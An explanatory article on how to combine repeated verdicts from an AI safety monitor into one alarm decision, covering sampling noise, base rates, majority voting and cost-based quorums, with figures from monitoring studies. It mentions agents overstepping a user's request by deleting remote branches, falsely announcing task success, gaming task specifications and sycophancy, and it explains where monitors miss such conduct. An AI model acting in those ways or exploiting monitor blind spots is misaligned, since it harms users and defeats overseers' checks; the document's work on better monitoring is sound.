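# How to combine repeated verdicts from an AI monitor into one decision

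## Why a monitor's verdicts vary and what its errors cost

An AI monitor is a language model that reads a record of what another AI system did and judges whether the record breaks a rule. The item it judges may be a whole transcript, a single action or a piece of output. Each call returns a verdict, either a flag (an accusation) or a pass. An operator who calls the monitor five times on one item may get three flags and two passes, and must then decide whether to raise an alarm. A sensible rule for that decision depends on why the verdicts differ and on the consequences of the monitor's mistakes.

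Companies use monitors because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, produce more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hack by a swarm of agents. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI models analyse it. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a model-based reviewer as one layer of the company's internal system, which ends with human response.

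Many programmers now encounter a monitor daily in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its "auto mode", the monitor decides, in the user's place, whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For other actions, the monitor sees the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor. A first call answers yes or no in a single token (a word or word fragment), under an instruction to err towards blocking. If that call flags the action, a second call reads the same input and reasons in writing before it answers. The system blocks the action only if both calls flag it, so it already combines two verdicts into one decision. In one session, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches"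 and the agent set about deleting branches on the remote server, an action the monitor should block.

### Why two calls on the same item differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position, it computes a score y for every possible token, and the software then draws one token at random. A token's probability of being drawn is exp(y/T) divided by the sum of exp(y/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. If a monitor answers in one token, and on some item "yes" scores one point higher than "no" while all other tokens have negligible probability, the monitor flags that item on 73% of calls at temperature 1 and on 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of calls that flag the item approaches 100%.

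A monitor that reasons before answering makes hundreds or thousands of random draws, one for each token, and each draw influences the ones after it. One call may begin with what the user authorised and another with what the command would delete, so the two can reach different verdicts.

Setting the temperature to zero does not end the variation on commercial services, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, gave five hosted models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with every setting chosen to make the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave the same outputs throughout. The preprint of the same study, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, breaks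 the results down by task. On 100 college mathematics questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 44 correctly in all ten runs, 12 wrongly in all ten, and the other 44 correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. On 250 navigation puzzles with two possible answers, the format closest to a verdict, it answered 246 correctly every time, three wrongly every time, and one correctly in only some runs.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this changed a model's answer to a question. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. Across twelve hardware configurations at temperature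 zero, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for two models that do not reason at length. Atil and colleagues also found less agreement between runs when outputs were longer. None of these tasks was monitoring, but the results give some reason to expect a monitor that reasons in writing to vary more at temperature zero than one that answers in a single token.

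Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects that explanation, because the same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gives identical results to the last bit. The company, an AI developer, attributes the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of additions. The company sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions fixed regardless of batch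 size, all 1,000 were identical, though in a separate speed test this software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Atil and colleagues found that a small model on their local machines, without the usual speed optimisations, gave the same answers every time, which fits the batching explanation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the fix works only within one type of chip and proposes a method that works across types.

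A monitor can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. GPT-4o, for example, was consistent on the three navigation puzzles that it always got wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) objects that putting a random judge on top of a random agent compounds the instability, so its monitor detects trouble with fixed algorithms. This is a strong objection when the agent is still running, because a stray verdict can change what the agent does next. It applies less to a finished transcript, which no longer changes, so the only remaining randomness is the monitor's.

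### Error rates and the base rate

A monitor can err by missing a violating item (one that deserves a flag) or by flagging a benign item (one that does not). Its detection rate is the share of violating items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. Anthropic measured both rates for auto mode, using 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The first call alone had a detection rate of 93.4% and a false positive rate of 8.5%. Adding the second call lowered these to 83% and 0.4%. The second call therefore kept about eight in nine of the correct flags and about one in 21 of the incorrect ones. Because there were only 52 violating items, the 83% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

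A detection rate also depends on the test items as much as on the monitor. The same two calls caught 94.3% of synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a test in which the company planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. An updated version of the monitor blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers themselves refused 13.6%.

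The two rates trade off against each other. Suppose a monitor returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and the operator flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violating items but also flags more benign ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the operating curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the operator to a different point on the same curve. A better monitor has a higher curve, so it detects more violations at the same false positive rate. Repeated calls provide a similar score even when the monitor can only answer yes or no. Ten calls produce between zero and ten flags, and the threshold is the number of flags required for an alarm, called the quorum.

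To judge how far to trust an alarm, an operator needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are violating. For example, if a monitor flags 70% of violating items and 10% of benign ones on a single call, and one item in 1,000 is violating, a million items divide as follows.

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Benign items | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

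Of 100,600 alarms, 700 are correct, which is 0.7%, or one in 144. Odds give the same result. A flag is seven times as likely for a violating item as for a benign one (0.70 divided by 0.10), a factor called the likelihood ratio. The odds of a violation are 1 to 999 before the call, and a flag raises them to 7 to 999. With a perfect detection rate, still just under 1% of alarms would be correct (1,000 of 100,900). Reducing false positives would help much more. At the auto mode rates of 83% detection and 0.4% false positives, with the same assumed base rate, about 17% of alarms would be correct.

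The consequences of a monitor's errors depend on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the 99,900 false alarms in the table take more than 8,000 hours to review, and the 300 misses still go unseen. In auto mode, a false alarm does little harm because the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. A miss, however, can result in a deleted database. An operator who can quantify these consequences can use them to decide how many flags to require before raising an alarm.

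### The flag rate of an item

The 70% and 10% figures are averages over many items. Each item has its own flag rate, which is the probability that a single call will flag it. The detection rate is the average flag rate of the violating items, and the false positive rate is the average flag rate of the benign ones.

Separate calls on the same item are independent. Each has the same probability of flagging the item, regardless of what the other calls returned. At temperature zero this is only approximately true, because calls sent at the same moment may meet the same server load. When the item is drawn from a mixed set, the calls are not independent, because the first verdict gives information about that item's probability of being flagged.

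The effect can be large. Suppose every benign item has a flag rate of exactly 10%. A benign item that has been flagged once then has a 10% chance of being flagged again on a second call, and both calls flag 1% of benign items. Now suppose instead that a tenth of the benign items look suspicious and have a flag rate of 82%, while the others have a flag rate of 2%. The average is still 10%, so no test with one call per item could tell the two situations apart. But a benign item that has been flagged once now has a 68% chance of being flagged again, and both calls flag 6.8% of benign items. If an operator requires two flags out of two, the stream of a million items produces about 10,000 false alarms in the first situation and about 67,500 in the second.

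The probability that two calls both flag a randomly chosen benign item equals the square of the false positive rate plus the variance of the flag rates among benign items. One can therefore multiply the rates as if the calls were independent only when every benign item has the same flag rate. The same holds for violating items, with the detection rate in place of the false positive rate.

A flag on one of the 2% items is sampling noise, an error that another call will probably not repeat. A flag on one of the 82% items is a stable error. The item is benign, but more calls bring the vote share, the fraction of calls that returned a flag, closer to 82%. With enough calls, an operator can measure an item's flag rate as precisely as they like, but the monitor can still be wrong about the item. The verdict correlation, which is how strongly verdicts on the same item go together in practice, has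 to be measured.

### Five ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose again that five calls on one item have returned three flags and two passes. An operator who follows the majority raises the alarm. Another sets the number of flags required according to how harmful each kind of error would be, and may act on a single flag where a miss would be disastrous or require all five where false alarms are a serious problem. A third takes the share of flags, 0.6, or a finer score from the monitor, and compares it with a threshold calibrated on items whose true class is known. An operator could also keep sampling until the evidence for one side is strong enough, or divide the calls among monitors that use different models or instructions.

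## The case for taking the majority

An operator who takes the majority calls the monitor an odd number of times and raises an alarm if more than half of the calls return a flag. The rule works with yes-or-no verdicts and requires no labelled items or estimate of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, so a company can use it on a new kind of agent from the first day, before anyone has confirmed a violation.

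The rule also treats the two errors alike. According to May's theorem in voting theory, the majority is the only rule for two options that counts every vote equally, favours neither option, and responds to extra votes for an option in that option's favour. An operator who requires four flags out of five is treating a false alarm as the worse error, which is hard to justify without figures for the harm each error does.

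The main reason to take the majority is that voting reduces sampling noise. If a monitor judges an item correctly on most calls and errs on a few, the majority verdict is still correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how fast this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being correct, this probability is above one half, and the voters are correct or incorrect independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is correct rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches 1.

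For a monitor, the voters are repeated calls on one item. Let q be the probability that a single call judges the item correctly, which is the flag rate for a violating item and one minus the flag rate for a benign item. The probability that a majority of n calls is correct is

P(n, q) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. For five calls this comes to 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

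The proof compares n calls with n + 2. The two extra calls can change the outcome only if the first n were decided by a single vote. They fix a wrong majority when the correct side was one vote short and both new calls are correct, and they overturn a correct majority when that side was one vote ahead and both new calls are wrong. The first case is q/(1 − q) times as likely as the second, so the extra calls help on balance when q is above one half and do harm when it is below.

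This example uses the monitor that flags 70% of violating items and 10% of benign ones, and assumes that every item has the average flag rate of its class.

| Calls | Violating items flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 84% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 87% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.09% |

Taking the majority lowers both error rates at once, which moving the threshold on a single call's score could not do. In the stream of a million items with 1,000 violations, a majority of five catches 837 violations instead of 700 and cuts the false alarms from 99,900 to about 8,600. The number of calls should be odd, because four calls with a fair coin toss to settle ties are exactly as accurate as three (Liu, 2026, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*).

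These are ideal figures. Verdicts from one model tend to be wrong on the same items, which shrinks the gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries built from a single model. Grofman, Owen and Feld's formal version of the theorem also assumes that the two alternatives are equally likely before anyone votes, but violations are usually much rarer than that. If one item in 1,000 is violating, an item that draws exactly three flags out of five has only about a 4% chance of being violating.

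### What voting gains in practice

The most relevant test comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, of which 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern records of coding agents at work. The coding records average 49,400 tokens. Each item pairs a long piece of AI output with one written requirement, called a rubric, and a language model must decide whether the output satisfies it. One rubric, for example, asks whether a coding agent avoided revealing its hidden instructions. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The coding items are close to real monitoring, with an unsatisfied rubric corresponding to a violating item.

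The researchers tested voting on a fixed 20% of the items, with six models and nine calls per item at temperature 1. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on satisfied rubrics and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so guessing earns 50 points. On the coding records, using the majority verdict instead of a single call changed the score by the following number of points.

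| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.7 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

On the research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points at any number of votes. Peng and colleagues conclude that three to five votes bring most of the benefit, and the averages support this, although GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B were still improving at nine. Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The sample is a fifth of the coding items, or about 170, of which perhaps 30 are unsatisfied if the sample has the same mix as the whole. The score is an average over four categories of rubric, so one changed answer on an unsatisfied item can move it by nearly two points.

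GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got worse with more votes. To find out why, the researchers sorted its coding items by how many of the nine calls were right. On 80.2% of the items, more than half of the calls were right, and a majority of seven was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with a single call to 6.5% with a majority of three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven, and zero with nine.

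The final zero follows from the sorting, since an item that fewer than half of nine calls got right must have a wrong majority. The 10.5% accuracy of single calls is more informative, because it would have been about 40% if each call on these items had been close to a coin toss and the majority had happened to be wrong. Most of these items must be ones the monitor consistently gets wrong, with only an occasional correct call.

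When a monitor is usually right on some items and usually wrong on others, adding votes can make accuracy rise and then fall. In one of Liu's examples, a single call is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Accuracy is 60% with one call and 63% with five, but it approaches 60% again as more votes are added, because the majority becomes almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second. Whether voting will help cannot be predicted from the accuracy of a single call. Liu constructs five sets of items on which one call is 75% accurate, and with more votes, accuracy stays level on one set, falls on another, rises slowly on a third, dips and recovers on a fourth, and rises and then falls on the fifth.

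Tests on other judging tasks found modest gains or none. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments better than an average single run, and for two models better than the best of the three runs. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three rounds of voting raised the correlation between a speech transcript judge's scores and human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that taking three votes on legal documents changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, though it used only 30 test targets.

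Some of this spread arises because voting can only change the result where calls disagree. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that a majority of three can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls on the same item disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts, an operator can measure that rate without labels. One small model, asked at temperature 0.2 whether a sentence answered a question, disagreed with itself on about 0.6% of items, so voting could gain almost nothing. For another model, on a different task, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 changed the effect of five-call voting on accuracy from −0.06 to +2.57 points. The higher temperature also made a single call less accurate, so part of that gain only recovered accuracy lost to the extra randomness.

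Taking the majority of repeated verdicts improves consistency more easily than accuracy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared small numbers of calls with the majority of 50 calls to the same judge. One call matched that majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three calls, and 95% took eleven. An operator who wants the same item to get the same decision tomorrow therefore has a good reason to take the majority, although even the majority of 50 calls can be wrong.

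### The cautious monitor

Condorcet's condition requires a monitor to flag violating items more than half the time and benign items less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court, where each judge must be more likely to be right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The main objection to taking the majority is that many monitors meet only the requirement for benign items.

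A cautious monitor might flag 30% of violating items and 2% of benign ones. Its flags are good evidence, because a flag is 15 times as likely on a violating item as on a benign one, compared with seven times for the monitor in the earlier example. But if every violating item has a 30% chance of being flagged on each call, a majority of five calls catches only 16% of them, and a majority of nine catches 10%. In the stream of a million items, one call per item finds 300 of the 1,000 violations, while a majority of five finds 163 at five times the cost.

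An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the loss and believe that voting had worked very well. Almost all items are benign, so the drop in false alarms from about 20,000 with one call to fewer than 100 with a majority of five raises the share of correct decisions from 97.9% to 99.9%.

The fall to 16% assumes that every violation is equally likely to be flagged. If the monitor instead always flags the same three violations in ten and never flags the other seven, voting leaves the detection rate at 30%. So when the detection rate is below one half, taking the majority may lower it, and how much depends on how the flag rate varies between violations.

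Cautious monitors, which miss a lot of misbehaviour but rarely raise false alarms, are common enough to matter. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of outputs, each containing one case of misbehaviour and one benign answer to the same task. The share of misbehaviour missed ranged from below 10% to about 70% across models. Misses were especially frequent, and false alarms rare, for sycophancy and bias, where the AI changes its answer to suit the user or a hint in the question.

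In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models marked outputs as valid or invalid and tended to approve whatever they saw. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs, while a rule that rejected any output with at least four objections caught 30.9%. The votes came from different models, so the study does not test repeated calls to one monitor, but the arithmetic of a majority vote among lenient judges is the same.

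### Rewriting the prompt

A defender of the majority can reply that a monitor that misses most violations needs a better prompt, and that a threshold of one half is arbitrary only until someone adjusts the monitor to fit it. Suppose a more suspicious prompt raises the cautious monitor's flag rate per call from 30% to 60% on violating items and from 2% to 8% on benign ones. A single call now gives four times as many false alarms as before. But the two rates are now on opposite sides of one half, so voting moves them further apart, and a majority of five calls catches 68% of violating items and flags 0.5% of benign ones.

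RuVerBench offers some support for this. Peng and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, which instructed the model to accept a rubric as satisfied only if the output met it explicitly and completely. This makes a model more likely to flag. On the coding records, the strict prompt raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8, far more than voting did for either. Nine votes had made GPT-OSS-120B worse, and Yang and colleagues list it among the monitors that very rarely flag benign outputs, so it probably flagged too little to begin with. But the same prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points and GLM-5.1's by 4.6, so an operator cannot tell from the wording alone whether it will help a given model.

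A new prompt can also trade misses for false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required their monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, misses of explicit safety violations fell noticeably, but false alarms rose sharply. The requirement helped little with sycophancy and bias. Training the monitor gave similarly uneven results. One small model, trained on examples of unsafe code, went from missing 59% of such cases to missing none, with a false alarm rate of 3%. The same trained model missed 86% of cases in which an AI gamed the specification of a coding task, meeting the letter of the task but not its purpose. A monitor can thus catch one kind of violation more than half the time and another kind far less than half the time, and taking the majority of its verdicts would make it catch more of the first kind and fewer of the second.

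Some monitors cannot tell the two classes apart well under any prompt. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that announced success when the task had failed. Five judge models read the transcripts under five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the record turn by turn. In a further test, the judges also received the full task specification. No combination had more than a 0.65 probability of rating a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, where guessing would give 0.5. The judges took the agent's confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained usable signs of failure. With judges this weak, a prompt suspicious enough to flag most false claims would also flag a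 large share of the honest ones.

Rewriting the prompt therefore works for a monitor that already ranks violating items well above benign ones but sets its threshold in the wrong place. The operator has to test the monitor on labelled violations to learn whether it is like that, and whether the new prompt makes it flag each important kind of violation more than half the time. The great convenience of taking the majority was that it needed no labelled violations. An operator who has them could instead keep the original prompt and change the number of flags required.

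## The case for setting the number of flags by the cost of errors

An operator with labelled violations can catch more of them with a cautious monitor by requiring fewer flags for an alarm, without changing the monitor's prompt. The monitor that flags 30% of violating items and 2% of benign ones catches only 16% of violations when an alarm requires a majority of five calls. If two flags out of five are enough, the same calls catch 47% of violations and flag 0.4% of benign items, both better than a single call. The more suspicious prompt, if it worked as supposed, would catch 68% at about the same false positive rate, so both approaches are worth trying.

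The quorum for n calls can be any number of flags from one to n, and a majority is only one option. The table below shows the results of five independent calls to the monitor that flags 70% of violating items and 10% of benign ones, again assuming that every item has the average flag rate of its class. The last two columns apply these rates to the stream of a million items with 1,000 violations.

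| Flags required | Violating items flagged | Benign items flagged | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 2 | 409,000 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 31 | 81,400 |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.86% | 163 | 8,600 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% | 472 | 460 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.001% | 832 | 10 |

Only quorums of two and three improve on a single call in both respects. Lowering the quorum from three to two catches 132 more violations and adds about 72,800 false alarms, or 550 for each extra violation caught. Lowering it from four to three catches 309 more and adds about 8,100 false alarms, or 26 each. The majority rule, a quorum of three, is therefore the best of these rules only if a miss does between 26 and 550 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each false alarm, a miss must do damage equivalent to between two and 46 hours of the reviewer's time. A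 leaked password or a deleted database could easily do more damage than that, while an agent tidying up a file without being asked could do less.

### Deriving the quorum

The same limits follow from the likelihood ratio, which also gives a formula for other monitors. A flag is seven times as likely on a violating item as on a benign one (0.7/0.1), and a pass is one third as likely (0.3/0.9). If the calls are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. In natural logarithms, each flag adds 1.95 and each pass subtracts 1.10, so a flag weighs about 1.8 times as much as a pass. Two flags and three passes give a ratio of 7²/3³, or about 1.8, which is slight evidence of a violation even though most of the calls passed the item.

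Let L be the likelihood ratio of all the verdicts together, p the base rate, and R the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. After the calls, the odds of a violation are L × p/(1 − p). Staying silent risks a miss and raising the alarm risks a false alarm, so the alarm is the cheaper choice when these odds times R exceed 1, that is, when

L > (1 − p) / (p × R)

With one violation in 1,000 items, the right-hand side is 999/R. This gives a minimum cost ratio for each number of flags.

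| Flags out of five | Likelihood ratio | An alarm pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 11,600 false alarms |
| 2 | 1.8 | 550 false alarms |
| 3 | 38 | 26 false alarms |
| 4 | 800 | 1.2 false alarms |
| 5 | 16,807 | 0.06 false alarms |

The best quorum is the smallest number of flags at which raising an alarm is expected to do less harm than not raising one. An operator who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad should require all five flags. The number falls to four if a miss is 10 times as bad, three at 100 times, two at 1,000 times, and one at 20,000 times.

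For a monitor with detection rate d and false positive rate f, the required number of flags out of n is

[ln((1 − p)/(pR)) + n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − d))] / ln(d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d)))

rounded up. For the monitor in the tables, this comes to 0.36n + 0.33 × ln(999/R). The first term grows with the number of calls and the second does not, so the base rate and the costs move the quorum by a fixed number of flags however many calls the operator makes. They matter most when calls are few. Two extra flags hardly change a rule based on 100 calls, but they can turn "any flag" into "a majority" when there are only five.

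The formula also weakens one argument for the majority, that it treats both kinds of error alike. Suppose half of all items are violating and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The best quorum for this monitor is then two flags out of five, with an average error rate of 5.6%, compared with 8.6% for the majority. A majority gives flags and passes equal weight, which is the right way to treat the two errors equally only if the monitor is equally good at recognising violating and benign items.

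Economists worked out the general form of this rule for committees. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush found that the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability is to weight each vote by log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the voter's probability of being right. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that these weights apply when voters err independently and both options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, extended the result to unequal error costs and unequal prior odds. Repeated calls to one monitor all have the same error rates, so they get equal weights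 and the optimal rule reduces to counting flags.

### When the monitor is already cautious

The tables hold the monitor's error rates fixed. In practice an operator also chooses the prompt, and may already have chosen it with the costs in mind. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) studies groups in which each member has already set its own strictness to suit the costs and the base rate, as an animal might when deciding whether a noise is a predator. When real threats are rare or false alarms are costly, each member does best by reacting only to strong evidence, and then misses more than half of the threats. The group needs a quorum below one half to make up for this. In one simulation, where a false alarm cost ten times as much as a miss, the group did well with a quorum of 3.5% of the votes.

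A monitor prompted to flag only when it is certain needs fewer flags, even though the tables call for more when violations are rare and false alarms are costly. The prompt already accounts for the cost of false alarms, and a high quorum would count that cost twice. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm and one item in 1,000 is violating, the monitor with rates of 70% and 10% needs three flags out of five, while the cautious monitor with rates of 30% and 2% needs two. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the first call errs towards blocking, and the system then requires both calls to flag.

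Marshall and colleagues also give a check for any quorum. The required share of flags must lie between the monitor's false positive rate and its detection rate, because the share of votes flagging an item approaches that item's flag rate as the number of independent votes grows. For the cautious monitor, the range is 2% to 30%, so a majority requirement is far outside it. The check is a guarantee only when there are many votes. Requiring one flag out of five is within the range for the 70% monitor, but it quadruples the false positive rate.

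### Quorums of X-ray readers

Medicine had the same problem long before AI. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) compared four X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis. Five experts independently read all four films of about 1,200 people, for a total of 20 readings per person. On the same set of films, one expert found 50 suspicious cases and another found 100. Experts also disagreed with their own earlier readings. One reader's first pass through a set missed 22% of the cases the same reader marked on a second pass two to three months later.

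Yerushalmy then counted how many of each person's 20 readings were positive. At least one was positive for 262 people, at least six for 91, more than half for 62, and all 20 for 21. The choice of quorum could change the number of suspected patients twelvefold, and Yerushalmy wrote that the dividing line "must, of necessity, be arbitrary". He didn't need to choose one, because he was comparing X-ray techniques and the comparison came out much the same wherever he drew the line. *Reliability, Decision Rules, and the Value of Repeated Tests* (Politser, 1982) later examined the choice of rule together with the value of repeating a test.

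*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested voting rules with many more readers, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. The average radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with breast cancer for further tests and 33.6% of those without. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and applied three rules to their votes: a majority, a quorum, and a quorum with log-odds weights. They measured each group's average detection rate and average false positive rate on half of the mammograms, set the quorum halfway between the two rates, and tested the rules on the other half.

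All three rules did better than the best single radiologist in the group, and the gains levelled off at about nine readers. The quorum was more accurate than the majority, and weighting the votes helped slightly more. The halfway point between the average rates is 55%, which for five typical readers means three votes, the same as a majority, so the two rules should differ little in small groups. The halfway point is also close to the share at which the votes favour neither class, which is 56% by the formula. The halfway point is a reasonable setting when both classes are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, but neither is true of cancer screening.

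Wolf and colleagues therefore also tuned the quorum to particular aims. With five readers, one setting raised the detection rate from 76.2% to 86.1% while keeping false positives near the individual average. Another lowered false positives from 33.6% to 22.6% while keeping detection near its average. Both gains are useful, and the operator can choose between them after the readings are in. But a simple majority of five fully independent readers with the same average rates would achieve both 91% detection and 21% false positives. The radiologists must have tended to find the same mammograms difficult, even though they were different people who never conferred.

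### Quorums of language models

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models on a task similar to monitoring, checking whether the references in a bibliography are real and correctly described. They used twelve models as voters, with one call each at temperature zero, on a set of 1,119 references. The table below shows the results for three of the quorums, and its last column applies them to a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for conference submissions.

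| Models that must flag, out of 12 | Faulty references flagged | Valid references flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.1% | 2% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 19.1% | 8% |
| 11 | 49.5% | 4.7% | 18% |

At that base rate, requiring eleven flags is the best of these three rules if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring a single flag is best if a miss is more than about 157 times as bad, and requiring a majority is best in between. These thresholds come from counting the errors under each rule, so they do not depend on the models erring independently. Kim and colleagues argue that the decision to deploy such a checker should depend on its false positives, because a person must review every flag and each flag is an accusation against a named author. They add that detection matters more where a missed fabrication would do serious harm.

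Claude Opus 4.7 alone flagged 90.6% of faulty references and 15.4% of valid ones, better on both counts than a majority vote of seven out of twelve models. The twelve models' false positive rates ranged from 5% to 70%, and an equal vote gave the model at 70% as much weight as Opus. Log-odds weights address this problem, and changing the number of votes required for a flag does not make up for weighting the models equally.

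*HALLMARK* also contains evidence for and against acting on a single flag. When GPT-5.1 could look up references in several databases, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but the share of valid references it flagged also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same with a different lookup tool, and its false positive rate more than tripled. Each database is incomplete, so one failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. But when a program compared four fields of each reference with the databases, raising an alarm at one mismatch caught 75.9% of faulty references and flagged 13.9% of valid ones. Requiring two mismatches cut detection to 36.5%, because a reference with the wrong venue may be right in every other field. A low quorum suits checks that look for different faults, since each fault may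 set off only one of them. Repeated calls with one prompt all look for the same faults, so a lone flag more often means that the other calls judged the same evidence harmless.

The minority veto in *Beyond Consensus* is a quorum for judges that approve too much. Fourteen different models assessed feedback on students' programs, and an item was rejected if at least four of them objected. This rule caught more of the invalid items than a majority vote did and rejected only 4.5% of the valid ones. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number. Rejecting items after a single objection would have caught only 74% of the invalid ones, because no judge objected to the other 26%, and it could have rejected up to 42% of the valid ones.

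The formulas don't account for missing judgments. In the same study, about 9.7% were missing, mostly because a model had not followed the required answer format. Counting objections worked well despite the gaps. The similar-sounding rule of requiring ten approvals out of 14 did worse because it effectively counted every missing answer as an objection. An operator who sets a quorum for a monitor therefore also has to decide how to count failed calls.

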